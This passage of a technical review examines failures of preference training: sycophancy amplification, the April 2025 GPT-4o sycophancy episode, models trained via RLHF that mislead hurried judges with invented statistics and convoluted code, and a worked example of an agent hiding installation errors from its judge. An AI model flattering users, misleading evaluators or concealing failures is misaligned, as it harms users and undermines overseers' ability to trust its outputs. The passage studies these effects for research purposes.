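Shapira and colleagues suggest that there is almost no amplification when the reference policy is confident in its knowledge, because $p(1-p)$ is close to zero. The second column shows that this protection holds only when optimisation is weak. In practice, limited training also protects the policy, as it does against other rare responses.

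Whether agreement rises or falls under weak optimisation depends only on which kind of response has the higher average score, but under strong optimisation a few very high scores can reverse the result. Suppose every correction scores 1, while agreeing responses usually score 0 but one in ten is skilful flattery that scores 3. Corrections have the higher average, 1 against 0.3, and at a tilt of 0.5 agreement falls from 30% to 26%. At a tilt of 2 it rises to 71%. A developer who checked average scores or stopped after a short trial would expect training to reduce sycophancy.

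The paper also traces the score gap to the labellers. If their preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, the average gap equals the average log-odds that they choose an agreeing response over a correcting one. This average can be negative even when labellers choose agreement in most comparisons. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing responses each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is blatantly false and wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are $0.9\times0.405-0.1\times4.595\approx-0.09$, so corrections score higher on average.

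Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. For each factual question with a mistaken user, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses. Three open reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the team applied best-of-n sampling to a separate policy, sycophancy rose with n on the prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. A PPO-trained Llama model was also more sycophantic than the supervised model it came from.

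The 30–40% figure is less certain than the direction of these effects. The researchers produced one set of responses with instructions to support the user and the other with instructions to be accurate. They did not control for length or tone, so some of the gap may come from an encouraging style. The figure also means that corrections scored higher on most prompts, so the overall effect depends on which mistakes users make.

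### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company began restoring an earlier version on 28 April.

The next day, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In a second statement on 2 May, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, it explained that the update had "introduced an additional reward signal" based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But together the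 update's changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The theorem helps to explain why a change in weights could matter so much. In an invented case, the primary reward scores a correction 1 point above agreement, the thumbs reward scores agreement 1 point above the correction, and the reference policy agrees 30% of the time. Raising the weight on thumbs from 48% to 52% turns a 0.04-point advantage for the correction into a 0.04-point advantage for agreement. At InstructGPT's tilt of 50, that change raises the ideal policy's rate of agreement from 5% to 76%.

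Thumbs data may also be more biased than labellers' comparisons. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy gets worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the response, because people who hold a misconception will tend to reward answers that agree with it. ChatGPT's users rate replies to their own messages, whereas InstructGPT's labellers mostly judged replies to other people's prompts. Shapira and colleagues did not test this conjecture, but the GPT-4o episode fits it.

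*The User Is Always… a Genius!* summarises why OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Offline evaluations did not catch it. Testers were told to focus on tone and style, and their instructions did not explicitly mention sycophancy. Some testers reported that the model seemed slightly "off", but users responded well in A/B tests, which compare two versions on live traffic, and OpenAI went ahead. The A/B tests were weak evidence against sycophancy because, much like the new reward, they measured whether people liked the responses at the time.

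OpenAI also admitted, as quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*, that it had not fully recognised how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. A 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in *Science* found that interacting with sycophantic models reduced people's prosocial intentions and made them more dependent on the model. These harms arise after a conversation, so a rating given during it is unlikely to reflect them.

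### Does sycophancy begin before preference training?

Preference training can amplify agreement only if the model already agrees some of the time, and several studies have found that it does. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of its reinforcement learning. *Simple synthetic data* tested Google's PaLM models on the questions from Perez and colleagues. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 62-billion one, and by another 10.0% at 540 billion. Instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, increased it at every size.

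*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three open models. The first test below challenges a correct answer with increasingly forceful rebuttals and records how often the model abandons the answer. The second records how often the model sides with the user's opinion, where 50% would be neutral. The third averages four measures from ELEPHANT.

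| Test | Model | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a right answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
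| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. OLMo 3's largest increase in siding with users, 11.7 points, came from a later stage of reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which uses no human preferences.

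Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of the sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal representation that separates sycophantic from non-sycophantic answers, then measured how strongly each training example activated it. SFT and preference examples scored about equally on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model all came from SFT. Within the preference data, however, the chosen responses scored higher than the rejected ones for all three models, so those comparisons did reward sycophancy, though the effect on behaviour was small.

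Yao and colleagues explain some of the conflict between earlier studies by separating two behaviours. They tested 13 checkpoints from five families of open models on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt contained a wrong claim, every pretrained model shifted towards that claim, and the shift was larger when the claim came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable stranger. Some of this shift is priming, since merely mentioning an option had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement.

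When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pretrained models mostly kept their answers, but released models dropped more than half of the correct answers they had given with low confidence and between 6% and 52% of those they were most confident in. In Tülu 3, the tendency to give way was strongest after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced it. In OLMo 2, it grew at every training stage.

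They also show why counting changed answers can mislead. A claim changes an answer only if it shifts the log-odds toward another answer by at least the model's lead for its original choice. A shift of 2 overturns a lead of 1.5 but not a lead of 6. Post-training multiplied the typical lead by between 2 and 20, so released models often changed fewer answers in response to a claim in the prompt, even though the claim shifted their log-odds no less. This added resistance mostly disappeared in conversation. When the user's reply named a wrong answer, post-trained models adopted it 61–100% of the time, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence appeared in the original prompt.

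The results of the two studies seem to conflict, since pretrained models under pressure abandoned 59–78% of their answers in one and few in the other. This is probably because the studies challenged the models differently. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals with arguments and citations, which give a pretrained model a claim to defer to, unlike a bare objection.

This evidence shows that preference training is not the only cause of sycophancy, but it applies less directly to InstructGPT. The preference stages in both studies mostly used methods such as DPO instead of PPO with a learned reward. Also, frontier models that had been through preference training generated much of the SFT data for the models that Yang and colleagues studied. Some of the sycophancy that seems to come from imitation may therefore have originated in another model's training on human feedback. InstructGPT could not have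 inherited sycophancy in this way because its demonstrations came from people.

### Penalties, rubrics and better data

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that stops optimisation from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a fixed amount from every response that endorses a false claim:

$$\lambda=\max\left(0,\;\frac1t\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the first example, this penalty is 0.5 at any tilt, which makes agreement and correction score the same and keeps agreement at 30%. In the example with rare flattery, it is 0.86 at a tilt of 2, even though the average score already favours correction. Among all policies that agree no more often than the reference policy, the one this penalty produces is closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary RLHF would reach, so by that measure it preserves as much of the rest of the training as possible. The penalty does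 not remove sycophancy that was present before reinforcement learning.

The paper doesn't test the penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman had already tried a similar one, which CHAI announced in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a network's internal activity, to detect agreement, and subtracted its output from the reward. According to Shapira and colleagues, this reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

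Both approaches depend on the detector. The minimal penalty applies only when the user is wrong, so the developer has to know which prompts contain false claims. Penalising all agreement instead would also punish the model for confirming correct claims. The linear correction by Fein and colleagues failed because of the same trade-off. Users also often only imply their views, and during optimisation the policy may learn to endorse those views in ways the detector misses.

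Comparing answers with and without the user's opinion avoids part of this problem. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built a reward from separately scored criteria derived from the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. To score sycophancy, a language model compares the response with new responses to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and checks whether the substance has changed. This catches a model that adapts its view to the user even when nobody knows who is right, although it could also count a justified change of mind as sycophancy.

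The researchers fitted the weights of the criteria to rankings made by a language model and found that the resulting reward encouraged sycophancy. They changed the weight on sycophancy to a penalty, chose the candidate responses that then scored highest, and fine-tuned three models on them. The models became much less sensitive to users' opinions, including on topics left out of training. An ordinary reward model would have contained the same incentive, but without a separate sycophancy weight for a developer to inspect. However, the test used supervised fine-tuning on selected responses, which optimizes the reward less strongly than PPO does.

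It is much easier to change the reward model's input. Sharma and colleagues placed a short exchange before each conversation in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees to give them. Best-of-n sampling with the same reward model then selected less sycophantic responses, but the gain was limited. On the hardest misconceptions, with a policy instructed to deceive, the unmodified reward model chose a sycophantic response about 75% of the time, even with 4,096 candidates to choose from. A perfect judge would have done so about 25% of the time, because some sets of candidates contained no truthful response.

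Other remedies change the training data. *Simple synthetic data* proposes further fine-tuning on artificial examples, and Yang and colleagues recommend screening data from pretraining onwards. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when collecting feedback. That addresses the cause the company identified, but users may stay satisfied with a wrong answer if they never discover the mistake.

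## Labellers who err and labellers who disagree

A reward model that predicted labellers' choices perfectly would still learn their mistakes. In 2017, OpenAI had people judge clips of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover in front of the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the object. This fooled the judges into giving wrong labels, so the team added thick white lines to the scene to help them estimate depth.

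InstructGPT's excessive hedging may instead have come from labellers following OpenAI's instructions. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it arose partly because they told labellers to reward "epistemic humility", meaning honesty about the limits of one's knowledge. Labellers may then have favoured answers that hedged, and so trained the reward model to favour them too. The researchers did not test this explanation.

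### Confident answers and missed errors

People without such an instruction seem to lean the other way. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Some crowd workers rated the quality of the answers, while others marked errors and could look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a sample themselves. The table shows how many answers each group thought contained a factual error, leaving out refusals:

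| Tone | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers thought the assertive answers were the most accurate, but the researchers found them the least accurate. The researchers' figures are rough because they come from about 60 answers per tone and the researchers knew what they were testing. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

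Ratings of overall quality did not correct for this. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with quality, although good answers may have sounded more assertive. In an earlier part of the study, refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Workers also had trouble judging one property at a time. When the team showed them an answer to a different prompt, they marked more factual errors in it, although the mismatch did not affect whether its facts were right.

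Hosking and colleagues found some evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes models more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality. But the models differed in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect of RLHF by having people judge the same model before and after PPO. The study used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, a Deepseek model of the same size wrote programs, which counted as correct only if they passed every test for the problem,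 with an average of 34 tests per problem.

The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models. One learned from judgements that people had made of similar arguments without a time limit. The other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. There weren't enough human judgements to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot study, people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests.

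Thirty-five freelancers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

| Measure | Questions, specialised reward model | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
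| Judges' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that judges accepted, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases, so the extra approval mostly went to answers that were no better. With the specialised reward model, the judges were wrong on 58.5% of two-option questions, which is worse than chance.

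Less careful judging doesn't explain the result. Judges used the full three minutes on answers from both versions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the judges, depending on the task and reward. When the researchers trained a model on true correctness, it became more accurate, and its mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

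The judges' comments help to explain how the answers misled them. Before training, the question-answering model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent. After training, they were consistent and supported by invented statistics or selective quotations. Programs written after training were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so judges had to rely on their own tests. One of these programs passed every test that its judges wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program written for the same problem before training passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed the first test a judge tried.

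The programming result is partly built into the design, because the researchers rewarded the model for passing the kind of check that people make. They had some justification, since the reward's correlation with human judgements (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between two people's judgements (0.63). The question-answering results don't have this weakness, but the judges had only three minutes, and most people need about a quarter of an hour to read a 5,000-token passage. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about hurried judges and weaker evidence about careful ones. However, the specialised reward model had learned from people with no time limit, and the problem still occurred, so removing the limit from the training labels wasn't enough to prevent it.

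Asking more people to judge each response helps only if they make different mistakes. If five labellers each have an independent 30% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about 16% of the time. But if the same invented statistic fools all five, the majority is wrong too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) hypothesises, without presenting data, that the strain of doing distressing work for long periods may shift many labellers' judgements in the same direction. OpenAI's labellers reported little sign of such strain. In a survey, 18 of the 19 who answered found the work enjoyable and engaging, although about half of the labellers did not answer.

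### Judges who see only part of what happened

The robot's judges saw the hand from a single angle. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF does in general when judges can't see everything. In their model, judges form a belief about what happened from what they can see, then tend to prefer whichever outcome they believe to be better. Training therefore maximises the reward that judges believe they are getting. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true average reward of a policy and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ the average that judges would estimate. The judges overestimate some outcomes, by an average of $E^+(\pi)$, and underestimate others, by an average of $E^-(\pi)$, so

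$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)=E^+(\pi)-E^-(\pi)$$

Suppose RLHF finds the policy that looks best to judges, but its true reward is lower than the best possible policy's. Its estimated reward is at least as high, so $E^+ - E^-$ must be larger for it. This means that $E^+$ is larger, $E^-$ is smaller, or both. If $E^+$ is larger, the policy makes its results look better than they are, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. If $E^-$ is smaller, the policy gives up true reward to make a better impression, which they call overjustification. Neither definition requires the policy to intend anything.

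One of their examples is an agent that installs some drivers and then tries to install a program that needs them. The judge sees only a log, and the agent can run the second installation in a way that hides error messages. Suppose a visible failure is 5 points worse than stopping after the drivers, and a hidden failure is 6 points worse because nobody knows to fix it. A hidden failure and a decision to stop produce the same log. If the judge thinks there is a 20% chance that such a log hides a failure, the expected loss is $0.2\times6=1.2$ points, compared with 5 for a visible failure. Training will then favour hiding errors until the judge puts the chance of a hidden failure above $5/6$, or about 83%.

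Making the judge more suspicious doesn't fully solve the problem. If the installation is unlikely to succeed, the agent should stop after the drivers. But to a judge with 90% suspicion, stopping looks like a loss of 5.4 points, which is worse than a failure the judge can see. RLHF would then train the agent to attempt the installation anyway, so that the judge doesn't suspect it of hiding something.

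If developers know what judges believe when they see each log, they can sometimes work backwards from the judges' choices to the true rewards. Lang and colleagues prove when this is possible, and show that small errors in the model of the judges' beliefs then cause only small errors in the rewards. It is impossible in the installation example, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent hid error messages. A learner can infer only an average value for the two kinds of success from the judge's choices. It could therefore give a very high value to success with hidden messages, balance it with a low value for ordinary success, and still predict every choice correctly, however many comparisons were collected. The researchers did not test these results on people.

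### Helping the judges

The usual response is to give judges more help, as OpenAI did with the white lines. For language models, much of this help could come from other models. One model can point out flaws in an answer, or two models can debate opposite sides in front of a human judge. Models can also write test cases or divide a long task into parts that are easier to check. The argument is that people can often recognise a mistake once somebody points it out, even if they would not have found it themselves. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, most judges tried only a few easy tests, so a tool that wrote harder ones would have addressed the weakness directly.

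Wen and colleagues mention several studies of such help, including *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) by McAleese and colleagues and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) by Khan and colleagues. The titles give the main findings, and both are encouraging. But Wen and colleagues say most of this work has not tested whether the help catches subtle, misleading errors. They name one exception, Saunders and colleagues' 2022 study of critiques.

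The helper may also mislead the judge. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Si and colleagues, which found that people rely too much on a model's explanations when these are convincing but wrong. Training a critic on human approval gives it the same incentive as the model it criticises. Debate may be safer if the judge can tell which side has the better argument, because each side then gains by exposing the other's false arguments.

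Detecting the problem inside the model may be harder. Wen and colleagues tried a probe similar to the one Papadatos and Freedman had used to detect agreement with the user. The probe scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%, at detecting flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. But it did little better than guessing on programs from Wen and colleagues' own RLHF-trained model.

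### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

Better labelling can't settle a question when well-informed people want different answers. How much this matters for InstructGPT depends on the request. OpenAI's labellers marked only 7.7% of the reward model's training prompts as asking for opinions and 1.1% as asking for a moral judgement, but people can also disagree about how long, cautious or formal an ordinary answer should be.

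The 19 labellers who answered OpenAI's voluntary survey were not a cross-section of the world, or of any one country:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Ethnicity (more than one allowed) | 52.6% Southeast Asian, 31.6% white, 15.8% Latinx, 10.5% Black, 5.3% East Asian |
| Nationality (largest groups) | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American |
| Age | 74% under 35, none 65 or over |
| Education | 89% had a university degree |

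Ouyang and colleagues don't claim that their labellers were the right people to ask, and they list other groups whose preferences shaped the model. The researchers themselves wrote the labelling instructions and settled difficult cases. OpenAI's customers chose the prompts, and for most of the project they came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI's own employees. Customers' interests can also conflict with those of the people who use their products. For example, a company might want a model that keeps people on its website as long as possible, which may not be what those people want.

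The InstructGPT paper questions whether the average labeller is the right target when labellers disagree. For text that mainly affects a minority group, it suggests giving more weight to labellers from that group. InstructGPT's reward model could not do this, because its input was a prompt and a response, with nothing to identify the labeller.

### How one score combines different preferences

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this kind of missing information hidden context. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for students from poorer families. For the rest, knowing about the grant could determine whether they can afford college.

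Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and value an answer at 1.0 without the grant information and 0.9 with it. The other 20% value it at 0 without the information and 10 with it. The average value is 2.72 with the information and 0.80 without it. But 80% of comparisons favour leaving the information out, so the reward model scores the answer without it $\ln(0.8/0.2)\approx1.39$ higher. The comparisons show how many people prefer each answer but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the average values from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. With a weak KL penalty, PPO then turns the majority's preference into a nearly absolute one, as it does with a slight preference for longer answers.

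With more than two responses, though, the majority doesn't always get its way. If the data include every pair equally often, the reward model ranks responses in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average. Suppose that 60% of labellers rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Response | Wins against the other two | Average |
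|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

The reward model scores B highest, although most labellers prefer A to B and A to C. B's fitted score is about 0.31 above A's, so the model predicts that 58% of labellers prefer B to A, when only 40% do. Ranking B first may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last. However, the result depends on the data including C, which nobody ranks first. Without C, A would score 0.41 above B, and the policy would learn to give A instead.

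The Borda count also gives labellers a reason to lie. If the 60% who prefer A claimed to rank C above B, B's average would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, so A would win. Paid labellers with no stake in the result may have little motive to do this, but the risk is more serious when a company trains on ratings from the public.

Averaging does not harm the ranking if people's values differ from the average by random amounts that follow the same distribution for every response. The reward model then ranks responses by their average value. Problems arise when disagreement is concentrated on particular responses, as with the grant information.

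### Scores that record disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. In one version, it predicts an average $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability that a labeller prefers A to B is

$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide range is a sign that people judge the response by different standards. Unlike the disagreement in an ensemble of reward models, this spread is meant to remain even with unlimited data.

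They tested the idea on a dataset from Anthropic in which some labellers had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The reward model did not know which standard applied to each comparison. The researchers then tried it on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a model, and counted how often it scored the harmful answer above a safe one. These are the results for a version that predicts a probability for each of several possible scores:

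| Reward model | Standard used by labellers | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with labellers about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both, mixed together | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, using the average | Both, mixed together | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, using the low end | Both, mixed together | 13.4% | 66.2% |

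Ranking responses by the bottom 1% of their predicted range penalises an answer that does very badly by one of the two standards. This cut the preference for harmful answers by about half compared with the ordinary model, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points. Predicting a range didn't help by itself. The researchers did not train a policy with these scores. The ranking rule also gives something close to a veto to anyone who strongly dislikes an answer, which is sensible for instructions on making a weapon but not for a fair answer to a divisive political question.

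### Which opinions models express

Opinion surveys can help measure whose views a model's answers resemble. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the options with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Their similarity score depends on how far apart the answers are. If everyone in a group chose the first of four options, a model that always chose the second would score 0.67 and one that always chose the fourth would score 0.

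On most topics, the models resembled the American public about as closely as Democrats and Republicans resemble each other on climate change. Models trained with human feedback generally did worse than those with only pretraining. The table compares two of OpenAI's models:

| Group | davinci (pretraining only) | text-davinci-003 (human feedback) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
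| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

The model trained with human feedback was further from every group, but it had moved furthest from conservatives. Part of the reason is that its answers had become less varied. For example, it gave more than 99% of its probability to approving of Joe Biden, and no large group of people is that close to unanimous. Strong optimisation of a single score would produce this result even from a small majority. However, the study isn't a clean test of human feedback, because the companies had published little about how they trained these models. It also can't separate the influence of labellers from that of instructions, prompts or pretraining text.

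Feedback-trained models also moved towards the views of wealthier and more educated people. All the models represented some groups poorly, including people over 65, widowed people and Mormons. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually helped a little but solved none of these problems. Text-davinci-003 gave liberal answers on most topics but conservative ones on religion.

According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, Santy and colleagues used a different method and found a similar pattern, in which language datasets and models align disproportionately with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. Santurkar and colleagues warn against treating a closer match as the goal, because matching a group's views could mean repeating its prejudices.

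### Several reward models or one standard

A developer could train a separate reward model for each group or user, or give a single reward model information about who is judging, instead of averaging over disagreement. Ouyang and colleagues suggest models that can take on the preferences of a particular group, so that communities with different values could each use their own. Research on labelling gives this idea some support. Among the studies that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review, Davani and colleagues found that models that keep each labeller's judgements separate can do better on subjective tasks than models trained on the majority's choice. Gordon and colleagues' "jury learning" also preserves dissenting views.

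A separate reward model for each group would have little data to train on. Dividing InstructGPT's 33,207 ranked prompts equally among Santurkar and colleagues' 60 groups would leave about 550 for each. People also belong to many groups at once, and a group's average hides disagreement within it, just as the overall average does. A reward model for each user would avoid this averaging, but it would learn the user's misconceptions along with their tastes, which would make sycophancy worse. Santurkar and colleagues add that models that adapt to their users' opinions could create echo chambers and increase polarisation.

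Personalised reward models also face an objection of principle. As Ouyang and colleagues point out, a model that serves one group can still affect everyone else. If some users want abuse aimed at a minority, for example, satisfying them can harm that minority. Somebody still has to decide which preferences a developer may satisfy, and personalisation doesn't settle that.

The alternative is a single written standard for all labellers, which removes disagreement that comes only from interpreting the task differently. In Anthropic's data, for example, a developer who recorded whether each labeller was judging helpfulness or harmlessness could train two reward models and decide openly how to combine them. Outsiders can also read and criticise a written standard, whereas nobody chose the weights in a Borda count and few people know they exist.

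But a labelling standard doesn't make labellers agree, and it can be wrong. If OpenAI's instruction to reward humility did cause InstructGPT's hedging, a sensible-sounding rule made answers worse for everyone. A standard also has to leave room for taste, because no rule can specify how funny a birthday poem should be for every reader.

Personalisation makes most sense when an answer mainly affects the person who asked, as with tone or level of detail. For factual questions, a common standard is better, because a user's preference doesn't affect what is true. The hard cases are contested questions whose answers affect other people. Ouyang and colleagues doubt that any process could satisfy everyone on these questions, because people would disagree about the trade-offs as well as the answers.

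## Replacing parts of the pipeline

Since 2022, researchers have found substitutes for most parts of InstructGPT's pipeline. Replacing a part is also a rough test of whether it causes a given failure. If the failure goes away, the original part was probably responsible, but if it stays, at least some of the cause is elsewhere.

| Substitute | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | The separate reward model and reinforcement learning | Comparisons and the reference policy |
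| AI feedback | Human judges | Training on judgements of quality |
| GRPO | The value network | The reward and the rest of reinforcement learning |
| Verifiable rewards | Comparisons and the learned reward | Reinforcement learning |
| Rubric rewards | The single overall judgement | A fallible judge and reinforcement learning |

### Direct preference optimisation

DPO trains the policy directly on comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty. Rearranging that formula gives each response's reward as $\beta\ln z+\beta\ln Z$, where $z$ is the response's probability under the ideal policy divided by its probability under the reference policy.

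Computing $Z$ would mean adding up every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two scores, and $Z$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels. Putting the gap into the reward model's loss, and calculating $z$ from the policy being trained instead of the ideal one, gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\ln\sigma(\beta\ln z_w-\beta\ln z_l)\big]$$

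where $z_w$ belongs to the response the labeller preferred and $z_l$ to the one they rejected. The policy now doubles as a reward model, with $\beta\ln z$ as its score for a response.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one. The gap is $0.1\times\ln4\approx0.14$, which corresponds to a prediction that labellers choose the preferred response about 53% of the time. For that prediction to reach 73%, training would have to multiply the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Fitting even a moderate preference can therefore require a large change in the policy.

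In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and responding in dialogue. DPO is also much simpler, since the policy doesn't generate responses during training.

DPO also over-optimises, even though it uses neither PPO nor a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of $\beta$ for each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the ones in the dataset. As the KL divergence from the reference policy grew, win rates rose and then fell. When $\beta$ allowed a lot of drift from the reference policy, most models performed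 best after seeing only a quarter of the comparisons, so repeated passes through the data can't explain the decline.

The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning, $d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, also fitted these win rates. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so the data support the hump shape more than the exact formula.

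Some other failures also persisted. The smallest models relied most on length, and correcting for length changed the curve but did not prevent over-optimisation. A policy's accuracy at predicting preferences was also a weak predictor of the quality of its summaries, and for DPO and SLiC the two had almost no correlation.

The usual explanation for over-optimisation under PPO is that the policy moves to unfamiliar responses, which the reward model then scores inaccurately. DPO doesn't use a reward model to score new responses, so over-optimisation under DPO must have another cause. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues point out that the DPO loss depends only on responses in the comparisons and barely constrains the probabilities of others. Suppose that half of labellers prefer A to B, half prefer B to A, and nobody has compared either with C. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability,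 the loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability. A policy that answers A and B 50% of the time each therefore has the same loss as one that answers A 1% of the time, B 1% and C 98%. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences missing from the data.

PPO's explicit KL penalty would discourage the move to C, because it applies to the policy's own outputs. In DPO, as Raheja and Pochhi explain, the KL constraint holds only at the optimal solution, not during training. They also cite a theoretical result that methods using a fixed set of comparisons need data covering every policy they might learn, while PPO needs data covering only the best one.

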